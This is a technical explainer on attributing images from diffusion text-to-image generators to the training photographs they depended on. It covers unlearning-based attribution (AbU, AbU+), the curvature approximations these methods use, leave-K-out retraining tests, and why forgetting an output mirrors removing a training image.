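# Finding influential training images by making an image generator forget its output

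## What does it mean for a training image to influence a generated image?

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output of a trained model. For an image generator, the training examples are images, usually with captions. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) gives two motives for attribution. An artist may ask how an image would have looked without their portfolio, and a platform that pays contributors has to know whose data an output depended on. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) gives more technical motives, such as finding mislabelled or poisoned training data.

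Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, studied a generator trained on MS-COCO, a public collection of 118,287 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. One prompt in the slides for their conference talk is "A bus traveling on a freeway next to other traffic." The generated picture, together with this prompt, is the query image, meaning the image whose training sources someone wants to find. The training set contains many photographs of buses and roads. Which of those photographs did the generated bus depend on, and what would count as a correct answer?

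### How a diffusion model trains and generates

The bus generator is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. At each training step the procedure takes a training image $x_0$, draws a map of random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ is a whole number between 1 and $T$, where $T$ is typically 1,000. The fixed number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so a large $t$ leaves little of the image and a great deal of noise. The network then predicts the noise from the mixture. Its average error on a captioned image $z=(x_0,c)$ is the denoising loss:

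$$\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\epsilon_\theta$ for its noise prediction and $c$ for the text condition, the caption in numerical form. The squared double bars add up the squared errors over the whole image, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many draws of noise and timestep. A low loss means that the network can reliably separate this image from the noise, and in this sense the model "represents" the image well. Georgiev and colleagues use the loss as a stand-in for the probability that the model generates the image, because that probability takes too much computation to work with directly. The bus generator is a latent diffusion model, so $x_0$ is a compressed encoding of the photograph instead of its pixels. Some newer models predict the clean image instead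 of the noise.

Training uses gradients to lower the loss. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training procedure computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. Training the COCO generator took 200 passes through the photographs in batches of 128. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a photograph affects the model only through its own gradient. By the end, the effects of all 118,287 photographs are combined in a single set of weights, with no record of which photograph changed which weight.

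Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current picture, guided by the prompt, and a sampling routine removes some of it. This takes a few dozen to a thousand steps. $G_\theta(\epsilon,c)$ denotes the image generated from weights $\theta$, starting noise $\epsilon$ and prompt $c$. A random seed fixes the noise, so the same model, seed and prompt give the same picture.

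### Influence as a counterfactual

Wang and colleagues define influence by what would happen without the data. A set of training images is influential for a query image if a model trained from scratch without that set cannot reproduce the query image. Let $D$ be the training set and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure, so that $\theta_0=\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the original model. Removing a set $S$ of $K$ images gives the counterfactual model $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$. If the loss on the query image $\hat z$ measures how much of it the model has lost, the most influential set of size $K$ is

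$$S^*=\arg\max_{S\subset D,\;|S|=K}\;\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S))-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\mathcal{A}(D))\big]$$

Training involves chance, so a model trained "without" certain images has to be defined carefully. Murata and colleagues define the counterfactual model as one trained by the same procedure with the same settings and the same randomness, including the initial weights and the order of the data. Only what depends on the removed images changes. In one of the retraining experiments in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) also replaced the missing image with an all-black one, so that every other image kept its position in its batch. The definition compares two models and doesn't describe the chain of causes inside either of them. It also applies to larger units. *GUDA* (2026), a method for attributing images to whole classes or artistic styles,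 starts from the same comparison.

Nobody can find $S^*$ by search. With 118,287 photographs and $K=500$, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{118{,}287}{500}\approx 8\times 10^{1401}$$

and each set calls for its own model, at around 16 hours of training on A100 processors. If $K$ is left open, the count becomes $2^{118{,}287}$, a number with more than 35,000 digits.

The usual way out is to score training images one at a time. The leave-one-out effect of image $i$, which *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) writes as

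$$\Delta_i=\mathcal{V}(\hat z;\theta_{D\setminus i})-\mathcal{V}(\hat z;\theta_D),$$

is the change in some measured quantity $\mathcal{V}$, for instance the loss on the query image, when that one image is missing. An attribution method sorts the images by score and reports the top $K$. Computing the scores exactly would still take 118,287 retrainings, roughly 1.9 million hours or 216 years if run one after another, so practical methods estimate them.

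Even exact scores would be a simplification, because they rate each image separately. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same bus. Removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both receive low scores, but removing both might leave the model unable to reproduce the generated image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like its competitors, misses these interactions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds terms for pairs of examples to capture what the top-$K$ rule leaves out, and *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) notes that choosing a set by its members' individual scores is not provably guaranteed to find the most influential one.

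Single scores also become less informative as the training set grows. Dai and Gifford built generators out of many small diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data, so they could remove one source's influence completely by dropping the models trained on it. The larger the training set, the less any one source mattered, and some generated images were "unattributable", meaning that removing any single source made no noticeable difference to them. Because the experiments removed only one source at a time, they don't show whether such an image depends on a few hundred sources together. That possibility is a good reason to ask about the influence of sets.

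### Why resemblance is a poor substitute

Resemblance is an unreliable guide to influence, although searching for training images that look like the query takes little compute and often returns plausible results. A photograph can look very much like the generated bus and still be dispensable, because the model learned the same thing from a hundred others. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* compares resemblance and influence directly, on a scale small enough for exact retraining. It uses sets of 384 small images of handwritten digits or clothing, with one model trained on the full set and one more for each image left out. For every generated sample, it lists the eight training images closest in pixels and the eight whose removal changed the sample most. The two lists shared at least one image for 283 of 1,024 samples, compared with about 159 expected by chance, so resemblance carries some information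 about influence. Yet the lists had no image in common for nearly three quarters of the samples. Pixel distance is a crude measure of resemblance, and a better one might agree with influence more often.

A training image can even have a negative influence on a generated image that it resembles. Georgiev and colleagues scored training images separately at each step of generation. In one example, the model generated a red car on a grey background. A training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest positive score early on, while the shape of the car was forming, and the most negative score later, possibly because the backgrounds differed. These scores are estimates, not results from retraining, but a fixed measure of similarity could not change sign between steps.

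The two ideas coincide when a generator copies. Generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, and Wang, Efros and colleagues note in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that nearly all the influence then belongs to that single image. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* that models only replicate their training images when the training set is small for the size of the model, and produce new images when trained on more data. Most generators in practical use are of the second kind, so a search for copies finds nothing for most of their pictures, even though those pictures still depend on the training data.

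### The leave-K-out test

Though nobody can search for the most influential set, anyone with enough computing power can check a proposed one. This is the leave-K-out test. An attribution method names its top $K$ training images for a query, a new model trains from scratch on everything else, and two measurements compare the new model, $\theta^{-K}$, with the original. The first is the rise in the query image's loss:

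$$\Delta\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta^{-K})-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)$$

The second comes from generating the image again with the same prompt and the same starting noise, and measuring how far the result has moved:

$$\Delta G=d\big(G_{\theta_0}(\epsilon,c),\,G_{\theta^{-K}}(\epsilon,c)\big)$$

The distance $d$ can be the mean squared difference between pixels, or a comparison in the feature space of CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors according to their content. The loss covers the query image at all noise levels and over many draws of noise. Regeneration follows only one path from one starting point, but it produces an image, so a person can see whether the bus comes back.

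Wang and colleagues ran the test on 110 query images with $K$ set to 500, 1,000 and 4,000, or about 0.4%, 0.85% and 3.4% of the photographs. That comes to 330 retrainings for each attribution method.

The second measurement works only if retrained models turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. Otherwise the bus would vanish after any retraining, whatever images were missing. Diffusion models meet this condition, though there is no obvious reason to expect this of networks that start from different random weights. Georgiev and colleagues trained many diffusion models independently on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and found that images from the same seed were nearly indistinguishable from one model to the next. They called this seed consistency. Zhang and colleagues saw the same agreement across different network designs and training procedures, but found it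 largely absent in GANs and VAEs, two older families of image generator. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed a random 40% of the training images and retrained from scratch, and the same seeds still gave strikingly similar pictures. So when a picture changes a great deal after 500 chosen photographs are removed, the choice of photographs is the likely explanation.

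The agreement is not perfect, and the test needs a baseline. On the COCO generator, removing 500 random photographs lowers the CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures to 0.79, where identical pictures would score 1, and slightly raises the loss on the query image. A method's choices are therefore meaningful only if removing them has a larger effect than removing random photographs.

Seed consistency also limits what the test can detect. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on two sets of 30,000 face photographs with no image in common, and the same noise still led to similar faces. They attribute this to the two sets having almost the same average image and the same patterns of variation around it. A simple linear formula based on those statistics alone predicts much of each output,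 and when they split the data so that the statistics differed, the agreement dropped markedly. Much of a generated picture may therefore depend on properties of the whole collection that no small set of photographs determines. If the bus still appears after 500 photographs are removed, the test alone cannot show whether the attribution method chose the wrong photographs or whether no set of 500 would have made the bus disappear.

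### Curvature and machine unlearning

Methods that avoid retraining have to predict what the weights would have been without certain images. The gradient gives a direction for the change, but not how far each weight can move before the model gets worse. That depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The higher the curvature, the less the weights can move before the loss rises sharply. The full table of curvature, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 100 million weights, which is a modest size, the Hessian has $10^{16}$ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

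Machine unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. It tries to reach the retrained model $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$ by a short adjustment from $\theta_0$. The crudest version moves the weights along the gradient to increase the loss on the unwanted image. Without constraints, this also ruins the model's performance on unrelated images, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. More careful versions therefore use curvature to identify the weights that matter most for the rest of the training data, and limit changes to them. On the COCO generator, unlearning one image takes about two minutes, while retraining takes 16 hours. However, Murata and colleagues caution that the adjusted model is not guaranteed to match the retrained one for a given output.

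## How does making a model forget an image reveal which training images it depended on?

Unlearning could imitate the leave-one-out test directly. One would unlearn a single photograph from the trained bus generator, measure how much worse the altered model denoises the generated bus, then restore the original weights and repeat with the next photograph. At two minutes each, one pass through the 118,287 COCO photographs would take about 164 days. The altered models don't depend on the query, so one could reuse them for later queries, but only by storing 118,287 sets of changed weights. In the slides for their talk, Wang and colleagues call both storing and recomputing that many models intractable.

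Attribution by Unlearning (AbU) unlearns the generated image of a bus once, then measures how much worse the altered model denoises each training photograph. The photographs whose loss rises most count as the most influential. This approach, called mirrored unlearning, unlearns the generated image instead of each training photograph, so one run serves the whole training set.

The reversal also saves computation, because it unlearns only the generated image and measures the loss on the many training images. Measuring a loss takes only forward passes, in which the network makes a prediction from a noisy image. Unlearning also takes backward passes, which compute gradients. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that on one image classifier, computing gradients took up to 10.92 times as long as a forward pass and 5.36 times as much memory. They arrived at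 the same reversal independently, as did Isonuma and Titov (2024) in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, whose method unlearns a test set and records the change in loss on whole training datasets. All three methods rely on the hypothesis that the bus's effect on a photograph matches the photograph's effect on the bus, which needs separate evidence.

### The unlearning objective

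The bus picture was never in the training set, so strictly speaking there is nothing to unlearn. AbU treats the picture as if it had been a training example and looks for the weights that would result from taking it away. To find them, it adds the query image $\hat z$ to the total training loss with a minus sign and minimises the result over the weights $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)=-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)+\sum_{z\in D}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

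Minimising the first term raises the model's loss on the bus, while minimising the second limits any rise in its loss on the training photographs. Minimising both together therefore makes the model forget the bus with as little damage as possible to the training photographs. If the loss on some photographs rises anyway, the model presumably could not forget the bus without partly forgetting them too.

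Computing the second term exactly would mean going through all 118,287 photographs at many noise levels on every step. AbU replaces the term with a penalty from elastic weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced this technique in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) to let a network learn a new task without losing an old one. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for weights that matter more to the old task. For AbU, the old task is everything the generator can already do, and the new task is to forget one picture.

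The penalty comes from a standard approximation. Near the original weights $\theta_0$, the total training loss behaves like a bowl:

$$\sum_{z\in D}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\;\approx\;\text{constant}+\frac{N}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

$N$ is the number of training images and $\theta-\theta_0$ is the list of changes to the weights. There is no term for a slope because training has already brought the model close to the bottom of the bowl, where the gradient of the total loss is about zero. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how steep the bowl is in each direction. It is the average, over training images and noise, of each loss gradient multiplied by itself:

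$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)^\top\right]$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues list three properties that make this matrix suitable. It is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it can be computed from ordinary gradients alone, and it has no negative curvature in any direction. Because of the third property, moving the weights away from their original values can never reduce the penalty.

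The full matrix is as large as the Hessian, so AbU keeps only the diagonal, with one number $F_{jj}$ for each weight $j$. That number is the average squared gradient for the weight. The penalty then becomes a sum of separate springs:

$$\frac{N}{2}\sum_j F_{jj}\,(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$$

Penalizing changes to every weight equally would not work as well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With no penalty, the network forgot the earlier tasks as it learned later ones. With an equal penalty on every weight, it forgot less but could not learn the new tasks properly, because the penalty also held back weights that the old tasks hardly used. With the Fisher-weighted penalty, it learned the new tasks and still remembered the old ones.

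### The Newton step

Newton's method chooses a step by dividing the slope of an objective by its curvature. At the original weights the springs are slack, so the only slope comes from the query image and equals $-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)$. The curvature is approximately $NF$, since a single picture adds very little to the curvature of 118,287. Moving against the slope turns the minus sign into a plus, which gives AbU's update:

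$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)$$

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old weights. $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)$ is the gradient of the query image's loss, the direction in which changing the weights makes the model worse at the bus fastest. $F^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Fisher matrix. When the matrix is diagonal, multiplying by its inverse divides each weight's gradient by that weight's $F_{jj}$. The step size $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\bar\alpha_t$ of the noise schedule. $\alpha=1$ gives the full Newton step, and smaller values give a fraction of it. The update is divided by $N$ because the query counts as one example against the whole training set.

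Suppose two weights have the same gradient on the bus image, so that a small increase in either one raises the model's loss on that image by the same amount. If the first weight's Fisher entry is 100 times the second's, AbU moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first. Plain gradient ascent would move both by the same amount, and the change to the first weight would raise the loss on the training photographs far more than the change to the second.

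The update omits the term $-\alpha(\theta-\theta_0)$, which a complete Newton step would include to pull the weights back towards $\theta_0$. The omission makes no difference in a single step, because the weights start at $\theta_0$. Over many steps, the Fisher matrix still steers the weights towards less harmful directions, but only the size and number of the steps limit how far they go. Serrà and colleagues criticise existing unlearning methods for this lack of a bound, and their redesign stops once the model does about as badly on the query as an untrained network.

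### From forgetting to a score

Let $\theta_{-\hat z}$ be the weights after unlearning. AbU gives every training image $z$ the score

$$\tau(\hat z,z)=\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{-\hat z})-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

The first loss comes from the unlearned model and the second from the original. The second loss doesn't involve the query, so it can be computed once and reused for every query. A large positive score means that the model became worse at denoising the photograph when it forgot the bus picture, and a negative score means that it became better. Most photographs should score close to zero, because the penalty preserves the model's performance on the training set as a whole. The score doesn't use any measure of how closely a photograph resembles the bus picture.

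### What happens without the restraint

Wang and colleagues checked whether the penalty matters by replacing the Newton step with plain gradient ascent on the query's loss. In the leave-K-out test with $K=500$, the loss on the query image then rose by $3.5\times10^{-3}$, compared with $5.6\times10^{-3}$ for AbU. Removing 500 random photographs also raises it by $3.5\times10^{-3}$, so the ranking from plain gradient ascent did no better than random selection. Catastrophic forgetting is probably the reason. Losses rise across the training set, and the ranking reflects which photographs the model easily forgets more than which ones are related to the bus.

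Ko and colleagues, however, use plain gradient ascent, and it worked in their test on diffusion models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large public text-to-image generator, on images of a single concept and generated new pictures of it. For each picture, they scored the fine-tuning images, 50 original training images with similar captions and 50 random ones. A fine-tuning image consistently came first. This test is much easier than the COCO test because the model has only just trained on the right image, which has to be distinguished from only about a hundred others. The COCO ranking covers 118,287 photographs that all went through the same training, and the influence on a query may be spread over many of them. Ko and colleagues suggest that measures against catastrophic forgetting could improve their method.

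### Which weights to change

AbU also limits the damage by changing only a small part of the network. In a text-to-image model, the prompt affects the picture through cross-attention layers. These layers compare the features of the picture so far, $f$, with the features of the text, $c$:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W^q f)(W^k c)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)W^v c$$

Here $d'$ is the length of the feature vectors after the first two matrices transform them, and the softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one. For each place in the picture, the key matrix $W^k$ helps determine which words apply there, and the value matrix $W^v$ determines what those words contribute. AbU updates only the key and value matrices.

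The choice follows earlier work on teaching generators new concepts. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion on a few pictures and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their original size. The cross-attention layers held only 5% of the parameters but changed much more than the rest. Text features enter these layers only through $W^k$ and $W^v$, so Kumari and colleagues trained only those two and found this was enough to add a new concept.

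Wang and colleagues compared updating all the weights with updating smaller and smaller subsets, and chose the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers because they gave the best attribution. Serrà and colleagues describe the advantage over other subsets as only "some improvement". They update the ordinary fully connected layers instead and don't expect this to make a huge difference. A generator that takes no text prompt may have no cross-attention layers, so Wang and colleagues' choice can't be applied to every diffusion model.

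Training only a small set of weights can still alter other concepts. When Kumari and colleagues taught a model about moongates, which are circular garden gates, by training only these matrices, the prompt "photo of a moon" began to produce pictures like moongates. Mixing in other captioned images during training largely fixed this. The Fisher penalty in AbU serves a similar purpose, without the need to revisit the images during unlearning. Confining the change to the text pathway may also bias the scores towards what the prompt names. On Stable Diffusion, the scores of AbU's successor do follow text similarity closely.

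Wang and colleagues also tested the unlearning step separately from attribution. They unlearned 40 generated images, one at a time, and regenerated each from the same noise and prompt. They also generated pictures for other prompts to check whether the model retained other concepts. Good unlearning changes the target picture substantially and the others very little. The Newton step on the key and value matrices gave the best balance, whereas unrestrained ascent forgot the target but also damaged other pictures. The test supports the claim that the forgetting is selective, but it examined only outputs, and a model can fail to reproduce the target without having the weights that retraining would have given it.

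### Settings in practice

On the COCO generator, one Newton step is enough to unlearn an image. The loss on a single image varies greatly with the noise and the timestep, so Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, average the gradient for that step over 50,000 random draws of the two to make it accurate. To score each training photograph, they measure its loss at 20 evenly spaced timesteps instead of all 1,000. At each timestep they average the losses for the photograph's five captions, using fresh noise for each. That makes 100 forward passes per photograph and nearly 12 million for the training set, so the scoring takes far longer than the unlearning.

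These settings belong to AbU+, the 2025 version of the method. The same paper also applies it to Stable Diffusion, with much coarser sampling:

| Setting for AbU+ | COCO generator | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Value used for $N$ | 118,287 | 400 million |
| Newton steps | 1 | 1 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Noise and timestep draws for the gradient | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Timesteps per score | 20 | 10 |
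| Losses averaged at each timestep | 5 | 1 |

The step sizes are small fractions of a full Newton step. A full step would be right if the bowl-shaped approximation were exact and the Fisher matrix were complete, but neither is true.

One step was not always enough, and the original AbU took 100 steps on a benchmark of customized models that Wang and colleagues built in 2023. The benchmark fine-tunes a large generator on one or a few exemplar images, such as photographs of a particular object or works in one artist's style, then generates new pictures with it. The exemplars are known to have influenced those pictures, so an attribution method should rank them above unrelated training images. AbU found the exemplars for both objects and styles. But a setting that works on one model may fail on another, and the user has no retrained model to check the number of steps against. Ko and colleagues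 suggest using a training image as the query and adjusting the number of steps until the method ranks that image first, which requires no retraining. This checks only that the method can find an exact copy, which is easier than finding the sources of a new picture.

During training, photographs were flipped horizontally at random, so the generator learned from both left-facing and right-facing versions of the same bus. AbU therefore scores each photograph together with its mirror image. On Wang and colleagues' project page, the photographs that AbU retrieves for a generated bus match its pose better than those retrieved by other methods, allowing for flips.

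The score is still noisy because a loss estimated from a hundred random draws changes with the draws, while one small Newton step can change the loss on a photograph very little. Serrà and colleagues point out that existing unlearning methods subtract two losses measured with different noise, and their redesign uses the same noise for both models.

### Attributing one region of an image

A generated picture often contains several things with different sources. One of Wang and colleagues' examples has the prompt "A motorcycle and a stop sign." They locate each object with GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, and then run the forgetting only on the pixels inside the object's box. If $m$ is a mask with ones inside the box and zeros outside, this amounts to replacing the query's loss with

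$$\mathcal{L}_m(\hat z,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert m\odot(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so errors outside the box count for nothing. Each box gets its own unlearned model and its own ranking of the training set. The motorcycle and the stop sign lead to different training photographs, as one would hope.

The separation is incomplete, because the network still uses the whole noisy picture and the whole prompt to predict the noise inside the box. The evidence is also weaker than for whole pictures, because it consists of examples in which the retrieved photographs look plausible. A stricter test would be to remove the photographs attributed to the stop sign, retrain the model, and check whether the sign disappears while the motorcycle stays.

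### AbU+ and a better curvature estimate

The diagonal Fisher matrix treats each weight as if it acted alone. Weights in a network often work together, and a matrix for just two of them shows what the diagonal leaves out:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are equal, so AbU would treat every direction alike. But the curvature is 1.9 when both weights increase together, and only 0.1 when one increases and the other decreases by the same amount, because the two changes nearly cancel out for the training set. For query gradients of equal size, the exact Newton step moves 19 times as far in the second direction as in the first. The diagonal version moves almost twice as far as the exact step in the harmful first direction and only a tenth as far in the nearly harmless second direction.

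AbU+ keeps AbU's procedure but replaces its diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker factorization). EK-FAC builds on K-FAC, which *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced to speed up training. K-FAC gives each layer its own block of the Fisher matrix and ignores links between layers. Even one block is too large to handle directly. A weight matrix with 768 inputs and 320 outputs has 245,760 weights, so its Fisher block has about 60 billion entries.

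K-FAC shrinks the block by using the structure of the gradient. Let $a$ be the layer's input and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is then simply $g_i a_j$. Each entry of the Fisher block is an average of four factors, and K-FAC splits it into two averages of two:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_j a_{j'}\,g_i g_{i'}]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_{j'}]\;\mathbb{E}[g_i g_{i'}]$$

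In matrix form, the block becomes the Kronecker product $A\otimes B$, which multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $B$. Here $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ describes how the inputs vary together, and $B=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ does the same for the output gradients. For the example layer, $A$ and $B$ together have about 692,000 entries, compared with 60 billion in the full block, and we can invert the block by inverting only these two smaller matrices. The split would be exact if the products of inputs were uncorrelated with the products of output gradients, but this is only roughly true in a real network.

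George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, correct part of this error. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$, collected in the matrices $U_A$ and $U_B$, define a new set of axes for the layer. Each axis is a combination of weights, like "both up" or "one up, one down" in the example with two weights. K-FAC gets the curvature along each axis by multiplying an eigenvalue of $A$ by an eigenvalue of $B$, and the product need not match the real value. EK-FAC keeps the axes but measures the curvature along each one afresh, by projecting actual gradients onto it and averaging their squares:

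$$F_{\text{layer}}\approx(U_A\otimes U_B)\,S\,(U_A\otimes U_B)^\top,\qquad S_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left((U_A\otimes U_B)^\top\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\right)_i^2\right]$$

$S$ is diagonal, so EK-FAC is still a diagonal method, but along better axes. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, George and colleagues found that the gradient's components were far less correlated along these axes than along the original weights, so a diagonal approximation loses less there. EK-FAC thus estimates how weights within a layer act together, but it ignores the links between layers, and the accuracy of its axes is limited by the split into $A$ and $B$. George and colleagues prove that its approximation is never further from the true block than K-FAC's, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. They caution that a closer matrix does not guarantee a closer step, because the step depends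 on the matrix's inverse.

In the COCO retraining test, the new matrix improved AbU's results at every removal size. With 500 photographs removed, the query's loss rose by $5.83\times10^{-3}$ instead of $5.57\times10^{-3}$, a small gain given standard errors of about $0.17\times10^{-3}$. The improvement was clearer with 4,000 removed. The loss rose by $10.70\times10^{-3}$ instead of $9.78\times10^{-3}$, and the CLIP similarity between the original and regenerated pictures was 0.58 instead of 0.64. Storage grew from 438 megabytes to 1.9 gigabytes. The time per query stayed at 2.28 hours because AbU+ still has to measure the loss on every training photograph.

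## Why should forgetting an output say anything about removing training images?

AbU measures how forgetting the bus picture affects the model's representation of each training photograph. Influence is defined in the opposite direction, as how much worse the model would represent the bus picture if that photograph had been missing from training. The two measurements can rank the photographs differently, but they agree when the changes to the weights are very small.

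### Why the two directions agree for a very small change

An influence function estimates the effect of removing one training example without retraining. The derivation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) lowers the example's weight gradually instead of deleting it at once. Let $J$ be the average training loss, and let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the weights that minimise

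$$J(\theta)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\varepsilon=1/N$ the photograph $z$ has dropped out. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))=\varepsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta(\varepsilon))$$

Differentiating both sides at $\varepsilon=0$ gives $H\,\theta'(0)=\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. Removing the photograph therefore moves the weights by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss:

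$$\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_{-z})-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

AbU starts from the query instead. Write $\gamma$ for its step size $\alpha/N$. One update moves the weights by $\gamma F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)$. If $\gamma$ is very small, the loss on a photograph changes by its own gradient times that movement, so the AbU score becomes

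$$\tau(\hat z,z)\;\approx\;\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)$$

This is the influence-function formula with the Fisher matrix $F$ in place of the Hessian. The right-hand side is a single number, so it equals its own transpose. Because $F$ is symmetric, transposing the product only swaps the two gradients. For a very small step, forgetting the bus picture therefore raises the loss on a photograph by the same amount as forgetting the photograph would raise the loss on the bus picture. Ko and colleagues show that TracIn, an older method that sums products of training and query gradients over several checkpoints saved during training, has the same symmetry.

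### What a finite step adds

AbU does not use this formula to compute its scores. It takes a step large enough to measure and then runs the altered model on every photograph. The curvature of the individual losses now matters too. Let $g_z$ and $g_{\hat z}$ be the two gradients, and let $B_z$ and $B_{\hat z}$ be the Hessians of the photograph's loss and the query's loss. Forgetting the query changes the photograph's loss by

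$$\gamma\,g_z^\top F^{-1}g_{\hat z}+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,(F^{-1}g_{\hat z})^\top B_z\,(F^{-1}g_{\hat z})$$

and forgetting the photograph changes the query's loss by

$$\gamma\,g_{\hat z}^\top F^{-1}g_z+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,(F^{-1}g_z)^\top B_{\hat z}\,(F^{-1}g_z)$$

The terms in $\gamma$ are equal, but the terms in $\gamma^2$ differ. When the model forgets the query, the change in the weights is the same for every photograph, and photographs with sharply curved losses get higher scores. When the model forgets a photograph, the size of the change depends on the photograph, but the curvature is always that of the query's loss.

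A model with only two weights shows how much this can matter. Suppose the whole training set gives $F=\text{diag}(4,1)$, the query's gradient is $(2,1)$, and two of the training photographs have gradients $a=(2,0)$ and $b=(0,2)$. With a step of $\gamma=0.5$, forgetting the query moves the weights by

$$0.5\,F^{-1}(2,1)=0.5\,(0.5,\,1)=(0.25,\,0.5)$$

The linear scores are $2\times0.25=0.5$ for $a$ and $2\times0.5=1.0$ for $b$, so $b$ ranks first.

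Suppose each loss now has the same curvature in every direction: 8 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 1 for the query. The squared length of the weight change is $0.25^2+0.5^2=0.3125$, so curvature adds $\tfrac12\times8\times0.3125=1.25$ to the score of $a$ but only about 0.08 to that of $b$.

In the opposite direction, forgetting $a$ moves the weights by $(0.25,0)$ and raises the query's loss by $0.5+0.03$, while forgetting $b$ moves them by $(0,1)$ and raises the loss by $1.0+0.5$.

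| Calculation | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, either direction | 0.50 | 1.00 | $b$ |
| Forget the query, measure each photograph | 1.75 | 1.08 | $a$ |
| Forget each photograph, measure the query | 0.53 | 1.50 | $b$ |

The two directions now rank the photographs in opposite orders. With a step of 0.1, the mirrored scores would be 0.15 for $a$ and 0.20 for $b$, and the rankings would agree again. They start to disagree at a step of about 0.21.

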